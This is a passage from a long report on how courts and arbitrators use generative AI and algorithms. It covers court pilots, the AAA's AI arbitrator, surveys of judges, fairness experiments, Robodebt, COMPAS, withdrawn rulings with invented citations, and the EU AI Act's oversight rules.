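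The court's spokesperson told CalMatters that the pilot uses motions that judges have already decided, separate from live cases. If so, the court could easily compare the tool's drafts with the earlier rulings, which the drafts could not have influenced. It could then give some judges a draft and others only the filings, and see whether their rulings differ. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results. The court says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks and evaluates it every quarter, but it would not describe its criteria in detail.

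### The dispute over telling the parties

People with cases in the two courts cannot easily find out whether the tool was used in their cases. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the tests. The Los Angeles spokesperson's statement suggests there is nothing to disclose yet. However, the contract allows tests on live cases, and the earlier press report described judges already using the tool to draft tentative rulings.

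Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who changes a few words of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose the AI's use. Under California's statewide rules, judges should consider telling the parties but do not have to.

The Los Angeles court compares the tool to the clerks and research attorneys who have long helped judges with summaries and drafts. The comparison is partly sound, because courts do not normally tell the parties which clerk wrote a memo, and the judge is responsible for the ruling either way. But a judge can ask a clerk why a memo ignores the defendant's best argument, and over time she learns which clerks to trust on which subjects. A language model can also explain why it left the argument out, but the explanation may not be the real reason.

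Disclosure would also make the tentative ruling a better safeguard. The parties know the record and have a strong interest in finding mistakes. If they knew that a model had helped with the draft, they would have more reason to check its citations and look for missing arguments before the judge made her final decision. Some losing parties would complain about the model because they had no better argument, but a judge who had done her own analysis could answer them fairly easily.

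The question is more serious outside civil cases. The Los Angeles contract allows the tool to be used for motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials and for requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. At a lunch in March 2026, two senior judges told colleagues that it might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge present called the idea "outrageous". The court's chief executive and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, both denied planning this, though a court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it.

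These petitions often depend on what a remark implied in context, and prisoners usually file them before they have a lawyer. A tentative denial from the tool might therefore reach the judge before anyone had properly argued the prisoner's side. Klapper says he would be more cautious with criminal cases and would build any such feature with the court.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) goes further than the California courts by having a machine draft the final decision. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Courts rarely reconsider the merits of the decision, called an award, but they can set it aside for serious faults in the process, as a Quebec court did over an arbitrator's use of AI.

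The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties. It handles only cases decided on documents, without a hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution to generate awards, and reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that both parties must opt in. Volokh had suggested arbitration between consenting businesses as a good place to experiment with machine judges. The AAA's tool comes close to that, except that a person still makes the final decision.

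A case begins when the parties submit their arguments and documents. According to *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), the system reviews the submissions, identifies the issues and summarises the case. The parties then check the summary. In their launch statement, the AAA and its international division call the parties the first level of human oversight (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

This is a useful check that neither JudgeGPT nor Learned Hand offers. A builder who claimed for both delay and extra materials will notice at once if the summary mentions only the delay, whereas an arbitrator with a long file might not. Each party also has reason to read the summary of its own claims carefully. But the parties check the summary before the system has drafted a decision, so at this stage they cannot correct its reasoning or the weight it gives to a document.

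The system next drafts an award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the system applies a standardised rulebook and patterns from past decisions to the new facts. A human arbitrator reviews the draft for reasoning and accuracy, revises it as needed and issues the award. An AAA-ICDR fact sheet (2025) says the AI does not decide cases on its own.

How true that is depends on what the arbitrator does with the draft. She can change anything in it, including who wins. But Hochman's worry about judges applies to her too, so the AAA could ask her to write down a provisional result, based on the submissions and the checked summary, before she opens the draft.

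As of March 2026, the AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued its first award, so there were no results to evaluate. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found that many lawyers were interested but did not want to go first. Both sides have to agree to use the system, and a party that expects to owe money may see little benefit in a faster decision. The AAA advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, but it published those figures in an October 2025 fact sheet, before the launch, so they cannot come from completed cases. Once awards exist, the AAA could publish how often human arbitrators changed a draft, how often they changed the winner, and how long they spent on each case.

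## Surveys of judges and of the people they judge

Most courts have never run a trial of generative AI, but their judges may be using it anyway. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University asked a random sample of US federal judges whether they were. They contacted 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who compared an AI draft with his own ruling, is a co-author.

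About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. They preferred tools built for lawyers. The AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database, had attracted 38% of them, and ChatGPT 29%. When asked what they used AI for, they answered:

| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
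| Drafting letters, articles and other text not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting case documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges. The questionnaire did not explain what "make decisions" meant, so they may have had something minor in mind.

Legal research includes choosing the law that governs a case, so a tool that misses the best precedent may change the result if nobody looks further, even though a person made every decision. Research is the task for which judges most often reported that others in their chambers used such tools, at 40%.

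A third of the judges permit or encourage their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibit it, 18% discourage it and 24% have no official policy. The judges disagree less than these labels suggest. One judge who encourages AI does not let it write orders, and one who prohibits it lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Only 39% recalled their court's administration offering AI training, and 29% had attended. Among district judges, who run most federal trials, 17% had attended.

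### What 112 replies can show

Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for differences between the judges who replied and the 390 who did not. Judges who like AI may have been more eager to answer, or judges who use it may have preferred not to.

Of the 112 judges who replied, 69 (62%) had used AI at work, but the share for the whole sample depends heavily on those who did not reply. If 30% of them have used it too, the share is 37%; if 80% have, it is 76%. The replies alone are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. Bankruptcy judges replied much more often than appeals judges, but correcting for this changes the 62% by less than two percentage points.

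Some answers are also inconsistent. Of the 69 judges who said they used a particular tool, 15 later said they did not use AI in their work. Most of these 15 used the tool rarely or monthly and may have thought that too little to count. Without the 15, the share of users falls from 62% to about half, so the 62% figure is rough. The survey is still good evidence that AI is used in many federal judges' chambers and that few of the judges who replied rely on it every day. Use may be heavier elsewhere, as it was among the volunteers in the Pakistani trial.

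### What judges say about deciding and checking

In October and November 2025, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states for an hour each. West Virginia University's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) describes how the judges used AI to summarise long documents, organise case materials and prepare questions for oral argument. According to *Judicial use of generative AI*, a summary from the National Center for State Courts, all 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders".

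The researchers chose early adopters, so the interviews cannot show how common any practice is. Early adopters are also the judges one would most expect to want AI to do more, so it is more striking that they agreed a judge must decide. But they agreed on a principle, and a judge can sincerely hold it and still take her view of the facts from an AI summary.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several of the judges treated AI like an intern and delegated only questions to which they already knew the general answer. In 2023, Colin Birss, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, described doing much the same. Avery recounts that he asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, recognised the answer as what he had been about to write, and put it in his judgment. Checking the output against what the judge already knows is a sensible way to catch an invented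 rule, but it works less well when the judge's own answer is wrong, because a model that repeats the mistake will seem to confirm it.

Every judge interviewed worried about hallucinations, and some found that checking the output used up time the tool was supposed to save. Many judges in the Northwestern survey wrote that they, or their clerks, must always verify what AI produces. But the questionnaire did not ask how often they did so, and neither group of researchers watched anyone check output.

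Judges know they are supposed to check AI output, so they may overstate how much they do. Even an honest judge cannot report the errors she missed. If she finds two invented cases in a memo, she will reasonably think her checking works, even if she missed a third. She may also not know what her staff do. Two judges wrote that they did not know, or were not certain, whether others in their chambers used AI.

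Time is another constraint. One judge, who had 3,500 to 5,500 cases open at once, admitted they would probably not notice invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. A judge that busy may not check an AI summary much more closely. Another judge feared that, when editing other people's work, they would miss a nuance that would have been obvious to anyone who had done the work from scratch.

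In the best check that any judge described, a law clerk who had finished a research memo asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. The clerk was well placed to judge the answer because she had already done the research, but a court that did this every time would save no work.

Courts could find out much more cheaply how well judges check machine output. Software could record whether a judge opened the sources behind a summary. With the judges' consent, a court could also give them summaries of old cases, some with deliberate errors, and count how many errors they caught and how many accurate statements they rejected.

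### John Smith before a machine

A machine's decision might be accurate and still seem unfair to the people it affects. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this with vignettes, short invented stories that vary in a few chosen details. In every story, the decision goes against a man called John Smith. In one, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with an allegedly smudged lens. In another, a court denies him bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack when he robbed her.

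The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. If the algorithm decided, he had the hearing with a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The third difference was whether the decision followed a flowchart that let anyone see how much each factor mattered, or was too complex to describe simply. Each participant read one of the 24 versions and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

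In the first experiment, with 1,710 Americans in 2020, the algorithm's average rating was 0.47 points lower than the human's. The gap was about the same for the camera as for the prison sentence, even though ten extra years in prison were at stake in the second case. In the second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

A hearing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did the flowchart. (The effect of a hearing may be somewhat larger than this, since about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had one.) Together these gains roughly equal the gap, so an algorithm that offered both did about as well as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Their published results for the second experiment imply approximately these ratings, if the two effects simply add up:

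| | No hearing, no flowchart | Hearing and flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Algorithm | 3.9 | 4.4 |

A human who offers both a hearing and a flowchart still scores well above an algorithm that offers both. The two features raised ratings for the human and the algorithm, and if anything they helped the human slightly more. Adding them might therefore make a machine acceptable in place of an official who decides from a file and explains little, as many do, but it would not make the machine seem as fair as a judge who listens and explains her decision.

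Chen and colleagues also asked what participants believed about each decider. Statistically, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2%. These results count against the argument that people want a human judge mainly because they want someone to listen. They also suggest that machines with a good public record of accuracy might lose some of their disadvantage.

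The breakdown relies on assumptions that the researchers say they cannot verify. People who dislike the idea of a machine judge may call it inaccurate for that reason, and participants did rate the algorithm as less accurate even though the story described it as accurate. The four beliefs also leave about 30% of the gap unexplained.

Both experiments predate the release of ChatGPT, and most people now have much more experience of AI. Later evidence still points the same way, though not strongly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) concerns legal advice and mediation rather than judging. Its participants gave AI recommendations in general a near-neutral 2.92 out of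 5 for being trustworthy, fair and unbiased.

### Judges who use AI

People's reactions to a judge who uses AI seem to depend on what she uses it for. NCSC (2023) reports that lawyers and other people accept AI more readily when it does the initial search for information. Earlier research by Ric Simmons, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that people were sceptical of judges who rely on predictive algorithms.

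The most relevant experiments are in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025). Participants all read the same ruling about the permitted uses of a public park. Some were told that the court had worked alone, some that it had used AI for research, and some that AI had researched and drafted the opinion and the court had only approved it.

When AI had done both jobs, people thought the ruling had less moral authority, was less able to change moral beliefs and was a weaker sign of what society accepts. The ratings fell less when AI had only done the research. Avery found the same pattern for statutes. He concludes that keeping a person in charge does not fully protect people's respect for law.

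That conclusion is a little too broad, because the judge in the third version only approved the draft. Participants may have objected to her passivity as much as to the machine. A further group could read about a judge who wrote down her own view first, checked the draft against the evidence and rejected part of it. If their ratings matched those for the court that worked without AI, human interpretation would have restored the respect lost through using AI.

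Avery accepts that nobody has measured a fall in trust caused by courts adopting AI, and that political polarisation better explains existing distrust. He replies that adoption is early and often hidden from the public. His results give courts that want to seem legitimate a reason to keep it hidden, since people thought less of the ruling only when they knew about the AI.

### Why seeming fair is not enough

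Courts depend partly on people believing they are fair, but these studies measure only how acceptable people find a procedure when they read about it. Chen's participants never saw the camera, so they could not tell whether John deserved his refund, and they had no personal stake in the outcome.

The ratings would be a poor measure of actual fairness, as a comparison within the first experiment shows. Participants rated an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence about 4.4 on average, but a human arbitrator who refused a refund only 3.6. Few people would take this as a reason to let machines sentence people or to keep humans from deciding refund disputes. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have had less sympathy for a bank robber than for a disappointed customer.

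Chen and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit such perceptions with long hearings that change nothing or soothing but false explanations. A judge's signature on a draft she has not read could mislead people in the same way.

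## Cases in which human interpretation was missing or in doubt

Researchers can survey judges about how they check machine output, and court records sometimes show what happened when nobody checked it or when the people who found the mistake could not stop it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A computer program compared the income that people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records, and the agency asked them to explain any difference. If someone did not reply or could not find old payslips, the program spread the income evenly over the period in the tax record, often the whole year, and recalculated their benefits from the average. The program did not make predictions or generate text.

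Australian law, however, bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Averaging her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned $1,000 in each, including those in which she had no work.

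Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. She was entitled to the full $500. Someone who really earned $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only $50 (500 − 0.5 × 900). The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

Robodebt treated average income as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this mistake, because recognising it required knowledge of the law. Before the scheme, staff investigated differences in reported income one by one and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes years later.

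Several people did interpret the output correctly. According to a royal commission's 2023 report, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal against his rulings but continued to use averages against everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with debts could not easily learn about his rulings.

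Appeals to a human helped the few people whose cases reached Carney and did almost nothing for the rest. This supports Huq's view that repairing a faulty system matters more than reviewing individual results. But the appeals had also identified the fault more than two years before the government admitted it, and the agency had no duty to act on those findings when it lost.

Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court. The agency had told her she owed about $2,750, but when it obtained her actual pay records, the debt came to $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared the demand invalid because the decision-maker had no evidence capable of supporting it. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. He approved a settlement of $112 million on top of refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed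 to pay another $475 million.

### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis could not check the COMPAS risk score that a Wisconsin judge mentioned when sentencing him. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three scales.

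The judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. The company that sold COMPAS treated how the program weighted each factor as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had calculated the score. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it also limited how courts may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a judge who considers one must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge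 that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the scores describe groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- nobody had yet validated the tool's national comparison sample for Wisconsin;
- some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- its makers designed it for decisions after sentencing, such as treatment and supervision.

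These warnings are accurate, but they do little to help a judge assess the defendant in front of her. If she reads that a tool may overrate the risk posed by minority defendants, she does not learn by how much, or whether it has done so for this one. She might ignore the warning, ignore the score, or reduce the score by an arbitrary amount. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to find out how COMPAS worked. It had questioned both sides at the hearing and received few answers, yet had refused the company's request to file a brief.

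The sentencing judge later said that he had used the score to confirm his own view and would have imposed the same sentence without it. If so, the score did not harm Loomis, though it was also of little use to the court. But a judge's recollection is weak evidence of whether the score influenced the sentence. If it did, Loomis had no real chance to contest how the formula weighted the facts about him, and a formula can give too much weight to a correct fact. Nobody showed that the score was wrong about Loomis, but the secrecy of the formula made that very hard to do.

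### Two federal orders withdrawn

An invented quotation is much easier to expose, because anyone can look up the case. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers reported errors in them. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, and in October both said that staff had. The details below come mainly from Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) and, for the dispute in New Jersey, Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*:

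| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Whether the drug company CorMedix misled its investors | Whether Mississippi could ban diversity programmes in public schools |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, for research | A law clerk, for drafting |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| False content | Quotations that do not exist in the cited cases | Parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case |

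Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither decision had gone through the usual review in chambers. Neals already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, as did the intern's law school, according to his letter, which is quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The ban did not prevent the error and may have made it harder to catch, since a judge who believes that nobody in chambers uses ChatGPT has less reason to look for its mistakes. A fifth of the judges in the Northwestern survey had formally banned AI in their chambers and may face the same risk.

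Wingate said that his clerk had used Perplexity to bring together public information from the case file, and that the draft was published before anyone had checked it. Checking the citations would have caught the invented quotations, but a clerk could have done that without the judge considering whether to issue the order. What the judge had read and decided before the order went out in his name also matters, because it temporarily stopped a state from enforcing its own law.

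Wingate's first explanation had been less candid. When he replaced the order in July, he attributed the change to "clerical errors". According to PYMNTS, in October he called the order's publication "a lapse in human oversight". The faulty order had also disappeared from the public docket. Senator Grassley asked both judges to restore their original orders so that the public could see what had happened, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Neals has since put his policy in writing and improved his review process.

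Fake cases can also reach a judge through a lawyer. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* mentions a Georgia divorce decree that an appeal court overturned because the trial judge had relied on cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American trial courts. A rule that someone in chambers must look up every case before the judge signs would have helped, but a rule about how judges use AI would not have, because the judge may never have used it.

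Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tried an AI draft only after publishing his own ruling, came under suspicion although there was no sign of such an error. In February 2026 a federal appeals court reviewed his decision on the Texas election law and commented on an interview in which he had discussed using AI in a case of that kind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the appeals judges, who were not certain that he had meant the case before them but warned against even a public perception that judges outsource their work. Other judges may conclude that it is safer not to discuss their use of AI, which would make real failures harder to find.

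### Eleven discrepancies in a school dispute

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) arose from a dispute between divorced parents. The father, a wealthy man who had agreed to pay for private schooling, wanted to move their two children to a cheaper public school. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench) refused, and later ordered that the children stay where they were while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that second order before three judges.

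Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers sent the court a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's reasons, though the table in the judgment has 12 entries. In some, the acting judge cited a real case but gave a reference that leads to a different one. In others, he attributed to one case words that came wholly or partly from another. He also relied in five paragraphs on *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which does not exist.

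The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a librarian and a court researcher confirmed it. The acting judge had written that some of the references came from the mother's junior barrister. Both sides told the court that the barrister had supplied none of the incorrect ones. She had nevertheless been suspected for some time of inventing law, a serious matter for a barrister.

All three judges left the order in place. Justices Wright and Mahosi thought it was plainly right because moving the children in the middle of the school year would harm them, and they declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but thought the court had to do more because of the false authorities. She reasoned that the father was entitled to a decision based on law that exists, so she considered the question afresh using real cases and came to the same conclusion.

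Opperman did not find that the acting judge had used AI. She thought it the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but he had not yet had a chance to answer, and she considered it improper to question him in private. Her caution was justified, because people also copy references wrongly and mix up their notes. Such mistakes could explain most of the entries in her table, though *Lubbe* is much harder to explain that way.

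She did say that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, she would not have hesitated to hold that the father had been denied his right to have the dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone that right. In her view, a judgment must express the considered opinion of an accountable human judge. She also argued that, whoever wrote the text, other people must be able to find and check the law that a court relies on, and "names of non-existent cases are not law".

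The second argument is easier to apply, because a librarian can establish that a case does not exist without asking how the judge worked. But it covers fewer cases. If a model had written the whole judgment with correct citations, only the first argument would help the father, and he would probably not have known to make it.

Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge. She chose the Council partly because no other body was clearly responsible. The constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. The usual response to misconduct by an acting judge is to not reappoint him, which leaves no public finding and lets him go on practising as a lawyer.

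### The Quebec award

Three months earlier, the Quebec Superior Court had gone further in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), where Justice Martin Sheehan inferred that an arbitrator had delegated his decision to a machine. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the case as the first publicly reported one in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

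A care provider called Osman claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body for a period before its first resident arrived. Under their agreement, anyone who disputed a decision had to give written notice within 90 days. The health body refused to pay in November 2021, and Osman gave notice in August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

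In his own analysis in the award, the arbitrator cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award, none of which exists. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* adds a sixth authority, a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point because it concerned a 30-day limit set by statute and he needed one set by contract. The award's other citations were in his summary of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the outcome.

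That inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The false citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence that a machine decided the case. The arbitrator could have listened to both sides, decided that a notice about two and a half years late was too late, and then asked a model for authorities to support that conclusion. That would have been careless, but he would still have made the decision himself.

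Sheehan's judgment contains a good answer to this objection. He quotes the Quebec Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator who forms a view and leaves a machine to write the reasons loses that check. The same concern applies to courts that give judges finished drafts.

Sheehan accepted that clerks and research assistants may help with drafting, provided that the decision-makers remain responsible for the reasons. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, describes a South African precedent from his own career. In 1999, as a trainee lawyer, he wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, following the arbitrator's views and directions. The losing company found out from the bill and challenged the award in court. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the parties had agreed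 to the assistant's role and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. On that test, parties who knowingly choose a machine-drafted award, as the AAA's customers do, would have much weaker grounds for complaint, as long as the human arbitrator really decides.

The Quebec arbitrator's result may have been right. In 2012 the Court of Appeal had upheld a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Sheehan relied on that decision when he rejected the claimants' other argument, that the deadline was contrary to public policy. The arbitrator could therefore have cited a real precedent instead of the nonexistent ones he used. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently in a similar dispute, so the Quebec arbitrator might have reached a different result if he had examined the law more closely.

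Sheehan had no power to review the merits, so he ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He added that a court might let an award stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor point. In an ordinary appeal, the judges could also uphold a correct decision despite the faulty procedure, as they did in *FJL*.

India's Supreme Court takes a stricter view. In a judgment of July 2026, which Opperman quotes, it set aside the orders of two tribunals and declared that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they made no difference to the result. This rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check the precedents they cite, but it harms the winning party, who usually had nothing to do with the error. It would have invalidated the order protecting the two South African children because of an invented case, although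 three judges thought the order correct. Deciding the question again on real law, where a court has the power to do so, protects both sides better.

### Failures that never reach a report

These cases show how failures happen. A ban gave false reassurance, an unchecked draft went out, and in Australia a correct ruling had no effect beyond one person's file. They don't show how often failures happen, because errors that are caught in time or never noticed normally leave no public record.

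Newspaper reports of invented cases don't show how well a court's reviewers catch them. For example, two courts might each produce 1,000 orders with AI, and each have 50 first drafts that contain an invented case. In the first court, reviewers catch 49 and the losing party notices the other. In the second, reviewers catch only 25, and losing parties notice one of the 25 that remain. Each court has one case in the newspapers, although the second has issued 25 times as many orders containing invented cases. To tell the courts apart, someone would have to keep the drafts and check a random sample of orders.

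Reported cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove, such as the citation of an invented case. If a summary leaves out an argument, the omission may never come to light. Opperman searched for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had let AI determine the outcome, and found none. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because the losing side would have no way to tell if a judge had adopted a model's conclusion and then carefully checked its citations.

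Whether such failures are discovered also depends on who checks the decision. The South African father, the Quebec care provider and the parties before Neals and Wingate all had lawyers who could look up a case. Most people who received a Robodebt notice did not have a lawyer, and the practice lasted for years. ENSafrica's *Ghost authorities* describes an example outside the courts, in which the chair of a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees in South Africa relied on cases that do not exist. The employees went to court and had the proceedings paused, but many people in their position could not have afforded to do so.

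### A litigant who sued the judge

Suspecting that a machine was used is also much easier than proving it. In the Nevada divorce of T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself, Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions as frivolous, saying that they lacked a required heading, "Memorandum of Points and Authorities". Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts that Phillips replied that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that AI had read the motions and that the judge had not checked its work.

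The evidence was thin, because a hurried clerk could miss a heading. A language model would be unlikely to have trouble with capital letters, though a crude text search might. Phillips's history of lawsuits also gave reason for caution. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Nevada, a magistrate judge counted this as at least his tenth federal lawsuit over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and none of the others had succeeded.

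American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously. Phillips argued that a judge who leaves a decision entirely to a machine has not performed a judicial act. On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed his case. She held that issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge, and that the case had been before Parlade when she issued hers. Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that nothing in Navarro's decision supports the allegation.

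Phillips's argument had some merit, because immunity exists so that judges can decide cases without fear of being sued, and a judge who did not decide would seem to have little claim to it. Yet an exception for AI would allow any disappointed litigant to allege that a machine had written the ruling and demand to see the judge's drafts. It would also be odd to protect a judge who rules maliciously but not one who relies too heavily on software.

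The decision does not conflict with the one in Quebec, because immunity only protects the judge from having to pay damages. An appeal court can still overturn her ruling, and a disciplinary body can still investigate her. To win an appeal, Phillips would have needed to show only that his motions had met the rule, not that Parlade had used AI.

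## What laws and court rules reserve for a human

The courts in Quebec, South Africa and Nevada mostly applied rules older than chatbots, such as the right to a hearing before a court and the immunity of judges. Newer rules deal with AI directly, and nearly all of them leave the final decision to a person. They differ on the research, summarising and drafting that come before it, and few ensure that the person has what she needs to check the machine's work.

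### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are legal but must meet extra requirements. Point 8(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers systems that help courts determine the facts and the law and apply the law to the case. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court.

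The Act's clearest statement about who should judge is in *Recital 61*, under which AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not alone create a duty. No binding article of the Act expressly forbids a court from letting a machine decide a case. Anyone objecting to a machine judge would probably have to rely on the right to a fair trial or on a national constitution.

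The binding articles deal with oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
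- stop it.

This is close to a legal description of human interpretation, but it only requires that interpretation be possible. A court could buy a system that meets every item and then sign the drafts without reading them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly requires them to check each draft before a judge relies on it.

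The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, two competent people must separately confirm it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require a similar check for judgments.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls mainly on the system's maker, but the bias also depends on working conditions, which the maker doesn't control. Awareness is also hard to enforce, and overseers who know about the bias may still defer to the system when they have too many files to review.

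These rules do not yet apply to courts. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A court that installs a drafting tool before then may be able to use it without these protections until 2 August 2030, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

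### Organising evidence and interpreting it

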